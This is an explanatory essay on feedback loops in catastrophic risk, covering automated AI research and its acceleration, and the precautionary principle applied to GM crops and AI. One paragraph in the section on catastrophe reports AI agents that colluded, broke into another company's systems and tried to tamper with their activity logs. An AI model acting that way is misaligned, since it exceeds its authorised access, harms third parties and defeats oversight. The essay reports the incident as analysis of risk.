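In the illustrative model, a threat always wears down the response. If society also rebuilds a tenth of its lost capacity at each step, the largest threat it can contain rises only from 0.73 to 0.78, so a threat of 0.8 still overwhelms the response. If the threat instead alarms people into building capacity, so that the new R is R + 0.1T, a threat of 1.5 grows to about 1.9 by step 6, then shrinks and is gone by step 14. In this version the response eventually defeats a threat of any size, though a large one could do fatal damage before it peaks.

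Real threats can weaken or strengthen the response to them. Most infections leave the immune system better prepared for the same germ, and HIV is notorious partly because it weakens the immune system instead. After thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, Congress created deposit insurance, and runs on ordinary banks became rare. In early 2020, many countries reversed the exponential growth of COVID-19 within weeks by keeping people apart and expanding testing. Bales acknowledges that one AI harm could likewise help prevent others, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation.

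Jedlička's main objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that both include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies that slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. History suggests that people fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

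The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length and explain why they might fail. They also argue that AI-run surveillance and policing could stop a revolt before it became effective. The historical examples support both sides, since the Luddites did not stop the machines. Resistance isn't always stabilising. Jedlička expects the approach of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, which could slow its spread but could also destroy the trust that people need to manage it. The paper offers these cases as analogies and gives no estimate of how often crises make institutions stronger.

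Without such an estimate, the pattern that Douglas and Cotton-Barratt describe is hard to use for prediction. They mostly chose examples in which a person or institution was already failing. Suppose that ten of 1,000 crises end in collapse, and that response capacity falls before all ten collapses but also in 30% of the 990 recoveries (297). Falling capacity would then be a weak sign of collapse, because only ten of the 307 crises with falling capacity, about 3%, would end that way. To know the real figures, researchers would have to study recoveries as carefully as collapses.

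Such a study would have to take outside help into account, as two epidemics show. Böttcher and colleagues note that Ebola infected many of West Africa's already scarce nurses and doctors in 2014, which is how a disempowerment spiral would begin. They also cite a warning that AIDS could cause many African economies to collapse within a few years. The Ebola epidemic ended and the economies did not collapse, partly because foreign governments and charities sent money, medicine and staff. Recoveries like these are weaker evidence about a threat that affects every country at once, because no unaffected country would be left to help.

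## AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now help to develop better AI systems, which can then help more. This feedback loop worries people even though it damages nothing at first. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on repetition, in which one system designs a second, which designs a third, and each is better at designing than the last.

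The loop can start long before anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine. A developer's staff use the current model to write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train models. They use their findings to build the next model, which helps them more. Older technologies have similar loops. For example, engineers use computers to design computer chips. But in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI may be different because it could take over nearly all of the research.

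Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI took no more computing power to run than today's systems. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

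Better software can be used in further research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to produce. Most analyses therefore assume a fixed stock of chips and examine whether software improvements alone could keep the loop going.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Good treated several different events as one. *Full automation* means that AI systems do all the work of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from the ability to automate, which exists once AI can make improvements as good as human researchers' at the same cost. A company could have that ability and still keep its human researchers, for example because regulators required it.

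*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because each discovery might make the next one so much harder that progress slows. Full automation may not be necessary either. In Tadepalli's model (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026), people always do some of the research tasks, but progress can still accelerate if the share they do shrinks fast enough.

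Researchers define *intelligence explosion* differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Tadepalli applies it to any self-sustaining acceleration that comes from software. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that advances which would otherwise take years happen in months or less. This last definition is the most useful here, because nobody expects infinite capability and a self-sustaining acceleration could be too slow for most people to notice.

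### When automated research accelerates

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, for instance how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. Let L be the amount of research labour. Economists who study innovation often assume that A improves at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β).

The number λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If L is fixed and β is above zero, the growth rate of A falls as A rises.

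Full automation changes this because L then depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. L is therefore proportional to A, and replacing L with A (and leaving out a constant) gives

dA/dt = A^λ × A^(1 − β) = A^(1 + λ − β).

This is the growth law dx/dt = xᵖ again, with p = 1 + λ − β. The growth rate is A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the *returns to research effort* (not the r in the logistic equation). An r of 1.4 means each doubling of total research effort brings 1.4 doublings of efficiency, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort.

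Chan and colleagues calculate how fast this could go using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, the second takes 3.4 months and the ninth about half a month. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

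If the doublings continued forever, A would become infinite after about 19 months, so the equation must fail before then. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. With λ = 1 and the same r, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. The dates therefore depend much less on this choice of λ than on whether r is really above 1.

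### How well anyone knows r

The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on AI progress. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, and for two of the three research areas they include values below 1. The highest estimate, 1.89, is for language models and has an interval of about 1.1 to 3.2. Tadepalli's list of published estimates also includes one of 0.83 for computer chess. If AI research as a whole resembled chess programming, progress would slow after full automation.

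The historical data come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. The labour data are also crude, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, and the result depends on how broadly they defined the field.

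Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. The equation also assumes that a better AI researcher is worth a fixed number of worse ones, but one brilliant researcher may have an idea that even a very large number of mediocre ones would never have. If so, gains in ability add more to research than the equation implies.

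All these estimates extrapolate a long way. Economists have tested such equations mainly on industries that improved by a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed an industry whose research workforce grew a hundredfold in a few months or years.

### The loop at today's level of automation

The condition r > 1 applies to full automation. To study the present, Cunningham and colleagues use the rule described earlier. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, add up the products and compare the total with 1.

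Under full automation, the rule gives the same answer as before. Software efficiency, A, affects its own growth directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β. It also acts through AI labour, because a 1% rise in A supplies 1% more labour, which raises the rate of discovery by λ%. The strength of this loop is therefore 1 × λ, or λ. The total, 1 − β + λ, is above 1 when λ is larger than β.

With partial automation, a 1% gain in software efficiency adds less than 1% to research effort, because people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three factors:

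r × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better software) > 1.

They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one scale. They estimate from past models that the third factor is about 6.5. Progress therefore accelerates without outside help if the middle factor exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than about 15%.

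The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the company's first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6.

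Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. It also describes only the tasks people do. Research depends on experiments and computing power as well as labour, so total research output would rise by less. But the 9% figure is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising.

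This result is consistent with an r of 1.2 to 1.9. Under full automation, the other two factors multiply to 1, so r alone determines whether progress accelerates. Today they multiply to less than 0.6, so the loop can be below its threshold even if r is above 1. But with an r of 1.9, the strength of today's loop would be about 1.07, just above the threshold, so partial automation doesn't by itself guarantee that the loop is too weak. The comparison is rough, because the estimate of 1.9 counts only labour as a research input, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power.

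### What could slow the loop

#### Diminishing returns

The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but AI systems doing research may run out of ideas faster than people do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this by having AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, then nearly stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues report that people working on the same problem needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run in mid-2026, so they may not hold for later models.

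#### Experiments

A shortage of computing power could slow AI research even if AI systems did the work, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers. In 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and experiments took up most of the rest. A million AI systems doing research on today's chips might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, though developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones.

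A related difficulty is that some discoveries help only at large scale. One study that Tadepalli cites accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. It attributes 2,700-fold of that to changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves about 2.6-fold for everything else. With a fixed stock of chips, that kind of progress might soon stall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that developers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger, and that they might find different methods if the growth stopped.

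#### Data

AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet, and the supply is growing too slowly to support the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. This approach suits much of AI research, but it is less suited to biology and most other practical work, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

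Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration could be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at AI research, mathematics and software but much more slowly at messier work. A narrow acceleration can also stop early. For example, if a developer's code already runs at half the speed its chips allow, AI can at most double that speed.

#### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does some research tasks almost instantly, people's remaining tasks take up most of the time. In Tadepalli's equations, even unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. These figures use the paper's baseline assumption about how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. If progress on one task can't make up for that lack at all, the limits fall to twofold and tenfold.

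#### Waiting

A large training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the *generation time* and shows that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose that each round takes three months and that the first doubles AI's capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. Capability is then 1,024 times as high after one year, even though every round took the same time. Developers can also shorten a round by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

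### Efficiency and capability

In the equation for r, enough weak researchers can replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better research than Radford.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to be divided among more and more tasks. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits how much it can accelerate.

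Each has its own version of r. The efficiency of running AI models has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of research staff about 2.4-fold. For efficiency, r is the ratio of the two growth rates, ln 2.5/ln 2.4. Calculated from the unrounded figures, it is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so to estimate the return for capability, Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half of the time. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The estimated return for capability is 3.45, well above 1.

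Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the six inputs, and progress accelerated in 49% of the runs. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability that progress will accelerate. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs, which is a more reliable finding. Knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The paper combines four sources, whose estimates of this growth range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

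The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so the conditions for acceleration could be harder to meet than it implies. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than any person at choosing what to study, which could make acceleration easier. And it can't describe full automation, because it assumes people always keep some tasks.

### What companies and evaluators have measured

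The best evidence on today's loop comes from inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated how much of its research its model Claude leads. The next month Google DeepMind reported on the pace of its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). METR published two studies in November. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* contains METR's latest time horizons.

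| Measurement | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR: time horizon of AI models | Doubles about every 3.6 months; now up to 27 hours | Covers tasks with answers that are easy to check |
| Anthropic: share of its research and development that Claude leads | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| METR: pace at which Anthropic's models improve | About twice the earlier pace | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
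| Google DeepMind: pace of its own progress | No significant speed-up | The company assessed itself |

Time horizons measure what AI can do in tests, which may differ from what it does at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real tasks. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time also grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts implied. This weakens the case for acceleration, but perhaps not by much. If real time horizons grew half as fast as METR's, Tadepalli's return for capability would fall to about 1.7, still above 1.

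Chan and colleagues describe Anthropic's 26% as the share of work that AI completes on its own with only high-level supervision. The figure is based on 378 categories of work, weighted by the time staff spend on each. It does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps people with the remaining 74%, so the true speed-up could be larger.

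METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from the use of AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Allowing for other sources of error, it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The tests favour work that is easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

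The result also depends on which models METR counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a figure of 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints.

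Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the loop may still be below its threshold. A loop of strength f eventually multiplies the progress that comes from outside inputs by 1/(1 − f), as in the climate example, so a strength of 0.5 would double the pace of software progress while staff and computing power keep growing. A loop above the threshold could also have produced a doubling by now. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether progress would keep accelerating if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips.

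Staff surveys report more dramatic gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the company's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a 12-fold gain over 16 ECI points would put the loop almost exactly at its threshold. But the internal model is more capable than Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain covers more than 16 points. The answers also came from informal polls, which METR regards as very weak evidence, partly because a speed-up for one person is not the same as a speed-up for the company. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

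In the October report, by contrast, Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of the code. The company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). This feedback may have strengthened in the weeks between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have counted forms of help that don't show up in the index. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend,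 so the October report still counts against the idea that every leading company has already sped up.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company judged that its models had not reached this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

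### What faster progress would mean for catastrophe

Faster AI research makes a catastrophe harder to prevent because it leaves less time, but it doesn't cause one by itself. A catastrophe would happen only if someone misused the resulting systems, people lost control of them, or society failed to cope with their effects. Any of these could also happen at today's pace of research.

If AI progress were ten times faster, a three-month safety test would span what is now two and a half years' worth of progress, and the developer might replace the model before the results arrived. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster round of the loop leaves less time to check a new model before it helps to build the next one. New laws take longer than safety tests, so they would fall further behind.

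Acceleration would matter less if protective work sped up equally. Chan and colleagues think this is possible in computer security, where attack and defence both consist largely of software. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to make vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

Speed also affects how much people can learn from accidents. If models improve in small steps, a moderately dangerous one may cause an accident that prompts better safeguards. Ord worries that larger jumps between models would remove this chance. Faster progress would also widen the gap between rivals if the time between them stayed the same. At ten times today's pace, a company with a six-month lead would be ahead by what now takes five years. A government or company might be able to use such an advantage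 to escape the checks on its power.

However fast automated AI research moves, an AI system with harmful goals could pass them on to its successors if people no longer understood the work well enough to notice. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that AI systems can work around the people and controls that are supposed to supervise them, although it didn't involve AI training its successor.

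Even if AI research did accelerate, several things could prevent a catastrophe. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it did in other fields, which would give people time to prepare. Laboratory experiments would still take time to run, and factories and supply chains would take time to build, so even a very capable system might not transform the physical world quickly. AI could also speed up research on its own safety, though how much this would help depends on whether safety research kept pace with capabilities. If capabilities advanced ten times as fast as today and safety research five times as fast, there would be half as much safety research for each advance in capabilities as there is now.

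## When a small chance of ruin should decide the matter

A regulator deciding whether to order a recall usually multiplies the harm from each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and compares the total with the cost of the recall. Take the faulty brake part again, which kills two people a year. Suppose replacing it costs $200 a car, or $100 million for all 500,000 cars, and the cars would otherwise stay on the road for ten years. The recall saves 20 lives at $5 million each. American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the recall is worthwhile.

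Cost-benefit analysis works well here partly because mistakes can be corrected. If the part turns out to kill four people a year, the regulator will see it in crash records and can still order the recall. The method is less reliable when harms depend on each other, and some losses leave nobody to correct the mistake.

### Why dependence defeats averaging

Imagine an insurer that covers a million houses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. It expects 1,000 claims a year. How far the actual number strays from 1,000 depends on how the fires are related. If n is the number of houses, v the variance of the outcome for one house and ρ the correlation between any two houses, the variance of the total is

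nv + n(n − 1)ρv.

If the fires are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is then about 32 claims, so nearly every year has between 900 and 1,100 claims. If ρ is just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 3,160, more than three times the expected number of claims. Selling more policies no longer helps, because the second term grows with the square of n.

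The total harm from many independent, moderate events is predictable because, by the central limit theorem, it roughly follows a bell curve. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, point out that interdependence removes this predictability. They use the financial crash of 2008 as an example. Data from the 1980s onwards showed a calm economy, while banks were becoming so entangled that one failure could cause many others. Versions of the theorem still hold when dependence is limited, as when a fire can spread only to the house next door, but the theorem fails when one cause can reach most of the houses.

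Interdependence can produce the fat-tailed losses described earlier, in which a few extreme events dominate the total. Wealth also has fat tails, so if two strangers together own $10 billion, one of them almost certainly owns nearly all of it. Human weight has thin tails, and two strangers who together weigh 300 kg are probably both heavy. Similarly, a country's yearly total of heart attacks never depends on a single day, but one outbreak may cause most of its losses from epidemics over a century.

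### Reversing the burden of proof

Governments had already endorsed a version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Taleb and colleagues propose a stricter rule that applies to fewer cases. Under their rule, if people suspect that an action could cause severe worldwide harm to health or the environment, nobody should take it unless those in favor prove that it is almost certainly safe.

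The rule is meant for ruin, a loss from which the affected system cannot recover. A gambler who loses everything cannot place the next bet, however good it is. Taleb and colleagues limit the rule to fat-tailed harm that can spread through a whole system. Their recommendations for each combination of these two properties are as follows.

| | Local harm | Harm that can spread through the whole system |
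|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, but calculate the risks |
| Fat tails | Safe with rigorous risk management | Apply the precautionary principle |

On this basis, Taleb and colleagues accept cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power. A reactor accident can be terrible, but experts have studied the risks at length and the damage stays regional. Precaution can also count in less extreme cases. People had a precautionary argument against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but they could reasonably weigh it against other considerations.

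Waiting for statistics is a poor strategy when the risk is ruin, because the first clear observation may be the ruin itself. Uncertainty about a model is also a reason for more caution, since it makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and a good outcome cannot make up for ruin.

### Taking a small risk many times

If an action has a chance p of causing ruin each time, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 10,000, the risk builds up as follows.

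| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. Someone who accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 exposures, the risk from each would have to be less than about one in a million.

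Their conclusion depends on the risk not falling fast enough. If p changes, the chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

This product stays above zero if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite and no single p equals 1. Suppose the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with each exposure because people learn from experience. The sum is then 1 in 5,000, and the chance of ruin never exceeds that, even over infinitely many exposures. If the risk falls more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first value, the sum is infinite and ruin is eventually certain. But this has no practical importance, because it would take about 10³⁰¹⁰ exposures for the chance of ruin to reach 50%.

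The calculation also assumes that each use carries an independent risk. If a new technology has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the world on first use, and is perfectly safe if it doesn't, then using it 10,000 times is no more dangerous than using it once. Anyone who applies the 63% figure to a real technology therefore needs to explain why surviving the early uses would not make the later ones safer.

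### If ruin costs infinitely much

Taleb and colleagues treat the cost of ruin as infinite because the loss is permanent. Multiplying an infinite cost by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected cost, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. But by this reasoning, a one-in-ten chance of ruin is no worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance. A government choosing between two policies, each with some risk of ruin, would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

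Novella (2014), in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, largely accepts zero tolerance for true ruin but makes an exception when its probability is extremely small. He imagines a fusion experiment that could provide cheap, clean power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth, and he would go ahead with it.

Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are small enough to count as zero. Life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will cause a global disaster. This answer prevents paralysis in daily life, but it requires a cut-off below which a probability no longer matters, and treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't help anyone decide where that cut-off should be.

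Treating ruin as a very large but finite loss works better than treating it as an infinite one. Price (2023) states in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. If a project would save 8,000 lives and its failure would kill all 8 billion people, the project breaks even at a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Someone who also counts the loss of a thousand times as many future lives would set the limit at about one in a billion. People will disagree about the numbers, but with a finite loss, the safer of two dangerous policies ranks higher.

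### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The rule gives no answer when both action and inaction could lead to ruin. Suppose humanity faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin every year, and a new technology would halve that chance but carry a one-time 1-in-500 risk of causing ruin itself. The technology would reduce the yearly risk by 1 in 2,000, so it would make up for the one-time risk in about four years. A strict burden of proof would still block it, because nobody could show that it was nearly certain to be safe. The statistician Andrew Gelman is similarly wary of burden-of-proof arguments, because they resemble a bet in which only one side can lose. But he agrees that risks that strike everyone together should be treated differently from car crashes.

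Taleb and colleagues prefer to remove the cause of a danger rather than add a new intervention, which may have unforeseen effects. When supporters of genetically modified (GM) crops warn of famine, they reply that hunger comes mainly from bad economic and agricultural policy. By their figures, the United States turns more than 40% of its corn crop into ethanol, enough food for two thirds of a billion people. This kind of reply is good when a simpler remedy exists and governments would adopt it, but it doesn't help against an asteroid, which people can't avoid by doing less.

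### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Almost any widely used product could count as systemic if people describe it broadly enough. The biologist Trevor Charles asked how anyone could tell global risks from local ones. In their *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb and colleagues say that the difference depends on how a system is connected. Bankruptcies cause other bankruptcies, and an overloaded power station passes the load to its neighbours. Such harm can spread everywhere if there are no boundaries to stop it, even if nobody can predict what the harm will be.

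But connections only make it possible for harm to spread. A disease that reaches a densely connected city still dies out if its reproduction number is below 1. Taleb and colleagues also apply their test unevenly. They exempt vaccines, and they exempt antibiotics if their use stays local. Yet their own appendix lists treatment-resistant bacteria among the unintended effects of antibiotics, and those bacteria can spread from one country to another.

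Taleb and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle clearly applies to genetically modified crops, and they recommend severe limits on them. The crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can remove the altered genes from nature. In 2014 almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified, so a hidden health problem could affect nearly everybody. Traditional breeders made small changes in many places, and a bad variety would usually die out locally, whereas companies now plant the same engineered variety over huge areas within a few years.

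Giovanni Tagliabue, a philosopher of the life sciences, replies in *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that "GMO" is not one kind of thing. Breeders have produced two potatoes that lack a certain starch, one by transferring genes and the other by causing random mutations, but only the first legally counts as genetically modified. Conventional breeding can also go wrong, as it did with the highly toxic Lenape potato. Tagliabue wants scientists to test each new variety for its own effects, regardless of how breeders made it.

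Taleb and colleagues answer that they classify methods by how much uncertainty each creates. But a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report that they cite as evidence ranked methods by how likely they were to cause unintended effects, and put mutation by chemicals or radiation at the top, above every form of genetic engineering. One way of transferring genes between closely related species ranked below ordinary cross-breeding. Taleb and colleagues reply that the ranking concerned genetic changes, not effects on whole ecosystems, and that three of the four riskiest methods were forms of engineering. On a later project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, they narrow their claim to crops with transferred genes.

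The claim by Taleb and colleagues that GM crops could cause ruin is weaker still. Novella considers invasive species far more dangerous than GM crops. Invasive species can devastate an ecosystem, but even then a new balance eventually forms. There is evidence that altered genes escape into wild plants, but an escaped gene does not necessarily cause growing harm. A gene for tolerating a weedkiller, for instance, helps a wild plant mainly where people spray that weedkiller. Many of the other dangers that Taleb and colleagues discuss, such as pesticide residues in food, could make people ill without threatening humanity's survival.

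The critics are too confident in the safety record of GM crops. Farmers have grown these crops widely for about thirty years without a global disaster, but even if the chance of ruin had been 2% a year, thirty safe years would still have been more likely than not. Taleb and colleagues rightly compare such a record to surviving a round of Russian roulette. They are less convincing when they add that judging the odds doesn't require biologists, just as judging the odds at casino roulette doesn't require carpenters. Someone still has to check that the roulette wheel is fair, and the equivalent check for crops is studying how genes spread and what they do, which requires biologists.

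Giving up GM crops also means losing their benefits. A review by Klümper and Qaim found that the technology had raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. The Philippine Supreme Court nevertheless relied on the principle in a 2015 ruling against GM crops, which Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, call a world first. The court withdrew the ruling the next year because the field trials in question had already ended.

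### Precaution and AI

Taleb and the philosopher Rupert Read, who both helped formulate the principle, have warned about AI, though not mainly about a runaway superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *What is to be done?*, Read doubts that anyone will build one. He still thinks AI could destroy or greatly diminish humanity by worsening other dangers, such as disinformation and accidental nuclear war, and he calls it insane to leave AI largely unregulated. In a February 2026 interview, reported in Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, Taleb warned about the stock market and possible bankruptcies among software companies.

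Other writers apply the reversed burden of proof directly to AI. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that developers of artificial general intelligence should have to show that its risks are manageable, but does not treat precaution as an absolute ban. In October 2025, AI pioneers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Gucia (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, counts more than 2,000 signatories. Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would not remove the danger. The proposed ban would not cover other AI development.

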